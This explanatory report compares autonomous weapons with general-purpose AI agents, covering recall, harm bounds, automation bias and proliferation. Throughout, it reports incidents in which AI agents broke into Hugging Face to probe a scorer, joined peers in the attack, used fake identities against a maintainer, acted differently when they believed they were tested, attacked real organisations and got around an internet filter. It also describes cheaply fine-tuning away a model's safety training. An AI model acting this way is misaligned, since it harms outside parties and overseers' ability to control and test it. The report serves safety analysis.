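METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs. OpenAI instead calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver", although it also describes agents reasoning about the scorer. The accounts may differ partly because they reflect different stages, since agents were already searching outside services for solutions on 9 July. METR's explanation fits the main attack better, because many agents could already produce the flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. This matters for prevention because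 hiding the answers more carefully would not have deterred agents that were studying the scorer.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One paused to consider whether it was authorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, but of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

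Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own result, because the information would help other agents. Pursuit of a higher score cannot easily explain this, since each agent's score depended on its own task. METR attributes the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their peers, which would fit OpenAI's suspicion about team training.

METR's evidence has limits. METR used AI tools that it describes as often unreliable to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it could not run the main model itself. It also inferred motives largely from the agents' reasoning text, which may omit some of what influenced their actions. The agents also worked under unusual conditions. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and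 surrounding software.

### Acting outside the authorised scope

An agent exceeds its scope when it does something its operator did not permit, even if this completes the task. Operators rarely list everything they forbid. Training mostly scores agents on results, so an agent that stops and reports a problem may score no better than one that fails. If no permitted method works, an agent that keeps trying can only use methods that the operator prohibited or never considered.

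AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident from late July. AISI ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, it used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

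Claude Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions and exceeded its scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often agents would exceed their scope elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI notes that the instructions did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet.

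Later results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, seem to conflict. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, cites a rate of up to 12% when it was unclear whether internet access was within scope. It also points out that flags for less serious misbehaviour hardly fell in OpenAI's simulation.

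Both results could be right. Ordinary coding tasks seldom give an agent a reason to attack anyone, so a model can do better on them and still be dangerous when a task is hard and the limits on it are vague.

### Behaviour that changes under test

Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in use. But tests often have recognisable features, such as invented company names and unusually neat scenarios. A model that has encountered many tests in training can learn to behave differently when it detects those features.

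In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. In one version, they told the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so its belief may not explain the whole gap.

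Such a gap undermines testers' statistics. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs and underestimate the risk by a factor of 20. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in this estimate without making it more accurate.

A model may also behave worse when it treats a situation as a test. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet.

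The three models involved behaved differently when they found evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. It eventually recognised in all four that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.
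- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their goals match what people intend). That is reasonable for a model that had been told everything was simulated, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real company. The newest model behaved best, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. OpenAI has the opposite worry about Astra, that it may recognise when it is being tested, and lists this among the limitations of its alignment results.

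### Nine failures ascribed to autonomous weapons

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that autonomous weapons are subject to many of the same problems as general-purpose AI. They list nine, including deception and resistance to shutdown. They were responding to a draft text by government experts at the United Nations, and they think the draft relies too much on testing and human control.

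One way to assess the list is by the abilities each failure requires. Three are especially important: a model of the system's overseers (an internal representation of who is watching and how they will react), planning over time, and learning in use. An image classifier on a drone normally has none of them. Its weights stay fixed during flight, and the same image produces the same labels on a test range as in a war. It outputs labels and scores, and other software determines how they are used.

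| Failure | What it requires | Can a fixed classifier have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box decisions | A network too complex for people to interpret | Yes |
| Degradation | A world that changes after training | Yes |
| No understanding of human values | No ability at all | Yes, as a landmine does |
| Immeasurability | Situations that testers did not foresee, or learning in use | Yes for unfamiliar scenes, no for behaviour that changes by itself |
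| Goal misgeneralisation | Training examples that fit more than one rule | In a weak form: it can learn the wrong visual cue |
| Reward hacking | A flawed score and a way to exploit it | Only in training |
| Specification gaming | A flawed rule or measure and a way to exploit it | Only in training |
| Resistance to shutdown | Planning, or training in which being stopped lowered the score | No |
| Deceptive alignment | A model of its overseers, planning, and a way to tell tests from use | No |

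Degradation is the distribution shift that troubles drone developers in Ukraine. Colijn and Podar are also right that engineers cannot tell from a network's weights why it produces a given output. But testers can measure a classifier's error rate without understanding how it works, provided that the test images resemble those it will process in use. Colijn and Podar therefore go too far in claiming that people cannot control or measure what they don't understand.

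The weak form of goal misgeneralisation is well documented outside weapons. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could also detect which hospital an image came from, which helps predict pneumonia if it is more common at one hospital. They often did worse on images from new hospitals. A weapon's classifier could similarly learn that vehicles on muddy tracks are usually military. It would then mislabel tractors as military, without pursuing any goal.

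As an example of reward hacking, Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that is tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire and begins attacking construction sites and fireworks. Something much simpler than AI, such as a munition wired to attack loud bangs, could cause the same disaster. In that case the fault would be in the design, and a trial with fireworks would reveal it.

Their example of deception is a surveillance system that does well in tests but raises false alarms in use to avoid being shut down for underperformance. To do this deliberately, a system would have to represent that it could be shut down, predict what its operators would think of its reports, and choose them accordingly. A classifier may also do well in tests and badly in use, but only because the images in use differ from those in the tests.

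People can make a classifier deceptive by training it to fail only when a trigger is present. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network that read road signs normally but labelled a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit. A saboteur could hide such a trigger in a weapon, and ordinary tests might miss it. The deception would be the saboteur's, so the remedy is to control who can alter the training data and weights.

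As an example of resistance to shutdown, the paper describes a unit that ignores a recall order because the order conflicts with an instruction to "defend at all costs". A classifier cannot interpret orders. A better radio link would let operators recall a drone that had lost contact, but it would not help with a system that disregarded the order.

### What more adaptive weapons would change

Colijn and Podar's best reply is that weapons will not remain this simple. Their paper is mostly about systems that adapt, such as one that learns during a conflict to attack bridges and power plants because this weakens the enemy. The strength of their reply depends on the kind of adaptation.

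Ukrainian engineers retrain classifiers between missions, but each version stays fixed in flight and can be tested before launch. A weapon that updated its own weights in the field would be harder to control, because the version in use would no longer be the one that passed the tests. It could gradually start attacking the wrong targets, even without a plan or any representation of its operators.

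Reinforcement learning makes weapons more likely to share the failures of general-purpose AI, because it trains a system to choose actions. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that reinforcement learning was already advancing aerial combat. In simulated dogfights that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. It won by relying on head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision.

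A weapon trained this way might learn to avoid shutdown without understanding what shutdown is. Suppose that in training, missions score zero if operators recall the drone, and recall orders fail to arrive when it flies behind hills. Drones that happen to fly behind hills will finish more missions and score higher, so training will make that route more common, just as it makes tampering more common in the coding example. Engineers could prevent this by not penalising recalled missions, but they would need to anticipate the problem.

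There is no good public evidence that this has happened. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulation in which a drone killed its operator because the operator kept calling off its attacks. He later said he had misspoken and that the simulation was only a thought experiment.

A drone that learns during flight to turn better still can't deceive its testers, because it has no representation of what they want to see. The simplest way to give a weapon that ability would be to put a general-purpose model on board, which would make all nine failures possible. The list is therefore a reasonable warning about some future weapons, but it doesn't describe a munition with a fixed classifier well.

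### Incompetence and competence

Aguirre argues that early AI systems are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. Accidents with purpose-built systems fit the first description, because better training can make a classifier's mistakes rarer.

General-purpose AI can do harm because it is competent. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that smarter agents are better able to deceive successfully, and less skilled agents could not have broken into Hugging Face. But present models also fail partly through incompetence. Mythos 5 treated the correct date as a sign that its surroundings were fake, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so agents that knew this could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They might then not have attacked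 Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have recorded false scores and might never have noticed.

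## Limiting and stopping each kind of system after release

Before launching a loitering munition, a crew can restrict what it may attack, where and for how long, and how many munitions take part. After launch, the munition stops early only if a recall order reaches it or a built-in limit takes effect. A company that runs AI agents on its own servers has more control because it can switch them off at any time. To use that control, it has to notice that something is wrong.

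### Limits set before launch

A limit on target type is only as good as the classifier. Limits on area and duration need only navigation and a clock.

They also prevent mistakes, because a munition that searches for longer scans more harmless objects. Suppose one flies at 100 km/h with a camera that covers a strip 1,150 m wide, as in the earlier example. It searches about 1.9 km² a minute. If each square kilometre contains 10 civilian vehicles and the software wrongly flags 1% of them as targets, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 17% in the first minute and 85% within ten minutes.

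In *Army of None*, Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for only about four and a half minutes, so the pilot has to know roughly where a radar is before firing. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours. Its crew can launch it without knowing of any particular radar, so they know less about what it will find.

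| Limit | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | The classifier | The software mislabels an object |
| Area | Navigation | The enemy fakes satellite signals, or the drone drifts |
| Duration | A timer, battery or fuel tank | Civilians arrive before time runs out |
| Number of munitions | The crew | The crew launches more before learning of a fault |
| Recall or abort | A radio link and an alert operator | Jamming, or nobody notices in time |
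| Self-deactivation | A timer or a battery that runs down | Some fuzes stay live |

The limit on numbers is the hardest for faulty software to break, because no error can make a munition explode twice.

### Jamming and recall

One main reason to give a drone autonomy is that jamming can cut its link to its crew, but the crew also needs that link to recall it. Designers have to decide what the drone does when the link fails. If it aborts, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and the autonomy has achieved little. If it continues, the crew cannot call it off when a ceasefire begins or a school bus drives into the area.

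An operator can sometimes recall a drone even when jamming prevents a pilot from steering it. The pilot needs live video, which takes millions of bits per second, but a recall order could fit into a hundred bits. A transmitter that puts the same power into far fewer bits can get them through jamming that would ruin the video. Strong jamming near the target could still block the order. A receiver for the order also adds cost, and the order needs a code that the enemy can't forge.

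Both armies in Ukraine also avoid radio jamming by controlling some drones through an optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone. The pilot keeps full control, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Designers can also limit what a drone may do after it loses contact. With terminal guidance, it can only continue towards a target the pilot has already chosen. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 m to the target in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for the scene to change. If the link fails at launch, a munition that flies 100 miles at that speed before choosing its own target is out of contact for over an hour and a half. The drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, so nobody could have recalled them even without jamming.

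### Weapons that outlast their purpose

Landmines are the simplest example of a weapon that nobody can recall. A mine laid to protect a trench can still explode after the army has left and a farmer has returned. *Landmine Monitor 2024*, an annual survey by a coalition of campaign groups, recorded at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. Of those whose status was known, 84% were civilians.

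Engineers can make mines that expire. Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup, such as a battery that powers the fuze and eventually runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The backup is useful because it works without a signal, even if the self-destruct mechanism fails.

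A loitering munition cannot keep searching for targets for years, because its battery or fuel runs out. But if it fails to explode, as some of Jajcay's drones did, it can leave a live warhead on the ground.

### A bound on accidental harm

Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that armies should consider how much damage a weapon could do before people regain control, as well as how likely it is to fail. If a person approves each target, someone may notice a fault after the first wrong strike. An autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep striking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

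This reasoning gives a simple bound:

wrong strikes ≤ the smaller of *M* and *N* × *r* × *T*

Here *M* is the number of munitions carried, *N* the number of units, *r* the rate at which each unit attacks, and *T* the time until people regain control.

If an army launches 200 single-use munitions, they can make at most 200 wrong strikes, whatever goes wrong with the software. If every munition attacks something and 5% of attacks hit the wrong target, the army should expect 10 wrong strikes. If the errors are independent, the total will usually fall between 4 and 16.

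Suppose a software update makes every munition mistake buses for trucks, raising the wrong-target rate to 60%. The army should then expect 120 wrong strikes. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault affects every copy of a system at once. If the munitions erred independently at a rate of 5%, 120 wrong strikes would practically never occur.

Scharre warned that an army could face large numbers of autonomous weapons failing simultaneously. A good average in trials doesn't rule that out. If launches normally average 10 wrong strikes, but a fault causes 120 in one launch out of 50, the overall average rises only to 12.2.

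Regaining control quickly would reduce the number of strikes. If 200 munitions each attack at an average rate of once every two hours and the crew can stop them all after 15 minutes, there will be about 25 strikes (200 × 0.5 × 0.25). With the faulty software, about 15 of them would be wrong. If jamming prevents recall until the batteries run out, the limit may return to 200 strikes.

An army that doesn't know about a fault may also keep launching. Ukraine reportedly uses an average of about 110 Hornets a day. If a fault like this one took a week to discover, an army at that pace would have launched nearly 800 munitions, and over 450 could have struck the wrong targets. Installing each update on a tenth of the munitions first would reduce the possible wrong strikes to about 45. This precaution takes little effort, but an army under attack may not want to wait a week to install an improvement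 on the rest.

The bound is on the number of strikes, not deaths, so a single strike on a fuel depot could still be a disaster. It also doesn't include the enemy's response.

### Escalation between machines

If both sides' weapons respond automatically, a mistaken attack could grow into a battle before anyone understands how it began. Suppose each side's weapons fire back 50% more munitions than were fired at them, and each reply takes 10 seconds. In the two minutes a commander needs to find out what is happening, there would be 12 replies, and the last would be about 130 times as large as the original attack (1.5¹² ≈ 130). If people had to discuss each reply for five minutes first, the commander could intervene before any were fired.

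Scharre calls such an event a "flash war", after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indexes fell 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The US regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes how a large automated sale set off rapid trading between computer programs, which passed the same contracts back and forth. The fall in the most important contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Scharre points out that war has no exchange that can stop both sides at once.

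In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe a wargame they ran in which experts played out a future crisis in East Asia, with both sides using autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

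The comparison with share trading also has a weakness, because drones take time to reach their targets. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 12 minutes to cover 20 km, and an officer could use that time to forbid another launch. Missiles, air defences and cyberweapons leave much less time. There is no well-documented case of autonomous weapons escalating a real conflict by themselves. Armies could test for such escalation in simulations, but a realistic simulation would need both sides' software, which neither would share with an enemy.

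### Whether supervisors catch errors

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though fully reliable gauges contradicted it.

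If supervisors of the 200 munitions approved wrong targets at that rate, the faulty software would still cause 78 wrong strikes, down from 120. Soldiers would be more afraid than students of killing the wrong people, but the professional Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado still trusted a false alarm.

Training may help people supervise these systems, depending on how much they receive. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course that teaches soldiers what a system can do, but not how it fails, might therefore make them worse supervisors.

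People can also make mistakes when the system's data is correct. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A weapon that acted on its own data might have avoided that particular error.

How well a person can supervise either kind of system depends heavily on how many decisions they have to check. Someone supervising 20 drones that each flag one target a minute has three seconds to check each target. AI agents can produce far more material to check. Reviewing the messages and files that agents exchanged in the Hugging Face incident would take one person over 580 hours, at 30 seconds each. Companies can use other AI models to monitor agents, but a monitor built from a model similar to the agents' may miss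 the same things they do.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

The Department of Defense's policy requires a weapon to complete its attack within the period and area that its commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon can comply only by stopping. But a weapon that is still within its limits can apparently keep going without contact. The department lists jamming among the causes of failure and wants to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended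 ways, but it sets no specific rule for a weapon that can no longer receive orders.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or expected environment requires a new review. If engineers retrain the software every few weeks, how often it needs a new review depends on which changes count as substantial. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

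How the directive would treat a weapon depends on what its operator selects:

- A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous, because a pilot has chosen the individual target. It needs no senior review.
- A munition that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a selected target.
- A supervised system that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or aircraft is autonomous but exempt from senior review. It still has to pass ordinary testing and legal checks.
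- Mines and autonomous cyberweapons fall outside the directive altogether.

The exemption for defensive systems is understandable, since their crews have so little time. But it would probably cover a Patriot battery defending a base, and the 2003 accidents involved Patriots.

Experts told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the review process without adding major new limits. The arms control analyst Michael Klare thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers the go-ahead.

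On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it annually. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

Other guidance already points towards less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements may be accurate, since the doctrine concerns the future. If the change happens, supervisors will have to notice errors that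 nobody has pointed out to them, which the students with a computer aid did badly.

### What an AI provider can do

A provider that hosts a model can close a user's account, limit how fast agents work, or shut down every copy at once, which matters because a fault in the model may affect all of them. Once the provider knows about a problem, these controls make *T* short in the bound on wrong strikes. *M* has no close equivalent for agents, because an agent does not destroy itself when it attacks and can keep going for as long as it has access to computers.

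A developer can take longer to discover that its agents are attacking someone than to shut them down. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Shutting agents down also doesn't undo what they have already done, such as stealing passwords or installing malicious software on other people's machines.

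Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic both took broader measures. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

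OpenAI soon had to stop again. On 20 September an agent in training got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI ended that training run and, by 25 September, had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

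A pause in training prevents accidents during training and delays new abilities, but has no effect on models already in use. Shelving a release keeps a model from the public, though the company's own staff may still run it. To stop the use of a released model, the provider has to withdraw access, which it may do slowly when there is no emergency. In late August, for example, OpenAI said it intended to cut off Cursor, a programming software company that SpaceX had bought, and proposed 12 November as the date.

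The pauses are good evidence that leading companies will sometimes accept delays for safety, but weaker evidence that they will do so whenever necessary, because each company chose when to stop and resume.

Trump's memorandum instructs US agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of AI models that the armed forces rely on. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had already taken coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

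The military case for this is reasonable, because soldiers could die if a supplier switched off their software during a battle. But it leaves the armed forces to notice and stop a faulty model themselves. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. The survey covered a small share of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so its findings are a warning sign but don't show how common these problems are across the department.

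### Published and stolen weights

None of the provider's measures work on a copy of the weights that someone else holds. The provider has no account to close, and its filters don't apply because they run on its own servers. If the provider pauses training, other people can still train the copy further, and a corrected version replaces the old one only if they install it.

In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not delete those that people had already downloaded.

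Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection once its weights are public. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most refusals from a published Meta model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. Developers have since tried to make such changes harder, but someone who holds the weights can keep trying without the developer knowing.

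A company can still gain time by keeping its best model private while open models lag behind, so the security of the weights is especially important. Copying a one-terabyte file at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours, so a company that notices a theft the next morning is too late to stop it. A thief who has the weights can run as many copies of the model as the available computers allow, for as long as those computers keep working, whereas 200 stolen munitions allow at most 200 strikes.

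## How drones and AI models spread to new users

Hobby shops sell most of the parts for a small attack drone, since racing drones use the same kinds of frame, motor, battery and camera. A weapon that follows or finds its own targets also needs a processor, software and an explosive. A new user needs trained people as well, and a steady supply of replacement drones because most are used up in a single attack.

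| Need | How hard it is to get |
|---|---|
| Airframe, motors, battery, camera | Consumer goods, many of them from Asian suppliers |
| Processor | Commercial electronics, under sanctions for some buyers |
| Recognition software | Free programs exist, but adapting them takes labelled images of the targets |
| Explosive | Armies have plenty, but most countries restrict civilian access |
| Trained people | Up to a day of training for guided drones, much longer for manual flying |
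| Supply line | Easy for a few drones, hard for thousands a month |

### What a drone costs, and what autonomy adds

Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* estimated that an FPV drone cost about $400 in early 2025. In April 2026, Vector's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* put the cost of drones with 10-inch propellers at 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, or roughly $230 to $800. Ukrainian manufacturers buy parts in bulk, so a newcomer might pay more.

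Autonomy adds little to a drone's price. According to Defence Matters, a drone fitted with the TFL-1, The Fourth Law's terminal guidance module, costs 18,500 hryvnias (about $450), about 10% more than one without it. That would put the module's price at about $40. The headline of UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives a higher price, which would be an increase of nearly 30%. The reason for the difference is unclear.

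The module is probably worth buying even at the higher price. If it makes a drone 30% more expensive, it breaks even if it also raises the hit rate by 30%, for example from 20% to 26%. Its makers claim that it multiplies hits by two to four. Nobody has published independent tests, but the module would save money even if the real gain were much smaller. CSIS reports that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target, while unguided ones need eight or nine. Eight unguided drones at $400 each cost $3,200, while two guided ones at $520 each cost $1,040.

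These prices are for terminal guidance only. A drone that searches for targets by itself also has to navigate without a pilot and process more of its camera footage, so it is likely to cost more.

### From one drone to a million

A new user can simply buy a single drone, but getting a million requires an industry. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024. In early 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only 10,000 of the drones ordered in 2024, or about 0.5%, definitely had AI guidance, and that the military was thought to want it in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. It is unclear whether the military reached that goal.

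Guided drones have become more common. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* describes a Pentagon contract with the software company Auterion. In July 2026, Auterion and a Ukrainian manufacturer began delivering another 50,000 guided drones, which Germany paid for, according to Janes. The two orders total eight times the 2024 figure. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, estimates that the country can make 8 million FPV drones a year, and the two orders equal only about 1% of that.

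That estimate describes capacity, and actual output may be much lower. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian defense technology market* (2026), a study by a Kyiv research centre, values the drones Ukraine made in 2025 at $6.3 billion, more than double the year before. It counts at least 150 companies in the sector. Some brigades also assemble their own drones, which official statistics leave out. According to the study, a shortage of government money for orders held back overall defence production.

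Some parts are hard to get in such quantities, though a group that needs only ten drones can ignore most of these supply problems. KSE Institute advises investors to reduce the industry's dependence on Asian suppliers of microelectronics, motors and sensors. China has banned sales of important drone components to Ukraine, and Vector lists Chinese New Year among the hidden costs of production. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that prices of parts for fibre-optic drones have swung sharply.

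Trained drone pilots used to be scarce. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying takes extensive practice. Autonomy therefore lets more people use drones, and it also makes each drone more likely to hit its target.

An organisation that can find out what works is harder to acquire. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, contrasts two examples. Civilian engineers and volunteers developed the Molniya, the type of drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, in what she calls "garage" conditions, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked in battle. Kronshtadt, an established defence company, announced in 2021 that a large drone would command up to ten smaller ones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used this system in combat, and by August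 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The two examples suggest that a cheap airframe and constant advice from the front were more useful than ambitious autonomy.

### Armed groups

Armed groups turned consumer drones into weapons well before the full-scale war in Ukraine. In October 2016, two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq recovered an Islamic State drone, which then exploded and killed them. The group later dropped grenades from quadcopters during the battle for Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, who then led US Special Operations Command, said that 70 drones had appeared over 24 hours and nearly stopped the Iraqi advance. In *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point traced the group's purchases through front companies to commercial suppliers in several countries.

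Drug cartels in Mexico, resistance forces in Myanmar and guerrillas in Colombia have all attacked with drones. Colombian officials blamed a drone for an attack on a police helicopter in August 2025 that killed at least 12 officers.

Pilots steered the drones in most of these attacks, but some groups have used drones that fly themselves to coordinates entered before launch. Russia said that the 13 drones that attacked two of its bases in Syria in January 2018 worked this way. The Houthis in Yemen, who rely on Iranian designs and parts, have a larger arsenal of long-range drones, one of which killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024. Drones of this kind cannot recognise targets, so they hit whatever is at the coordinates. There seems to be no well-documented case of a non-state group's drone using its camera to choose a target.

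Lack of need is a more likely explanation than cost, if guidance adds $100 or less. Autonomy is most valuable against heavy jamming, and many of these groups' targets had no jammers. This could change as police forces and armies buy more jammers. Autonomy would also help a group that has more drones than pilots, since five pilots can steer only five drones at once. The public record may also be incomplete, as it is for the Kargu-2 in Libya.

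### Training a model and copying one

General-purpose AI is much harder than a drone to build from scratch, but much easier to copy once built. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an agenda that favours building the means to halt AI development.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an estimate, marked as speculative, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that training would take one chip more than 5,000 years, or 20,000 chips about three months.

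Developers who follow the leaders need less computing power. Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability, close to GPT-5's 150. Its training took an estimated one-eleventh as many operations, which 2,000 of the same chips could perform in 12 weeks. Later developers have better methods and can train on text from stronger models. Even so, 2,000 advanced chips are far more than a terrorist cell or an ordinary criminal gang could obtain.

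Such groups don't need to train a model, because Moonshot and others publish their models' weights. When these groups can get the abilities of today's best closed models depends on how long open models take to match them.

### How far open models trail

Edwards and Emberson found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch's index. They compare this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. The lag in months is less certain than it sounds because it depends on which closed model an open one has matched, and the index has a margin of error of several points. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap so much that Kimi might be the better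 model.

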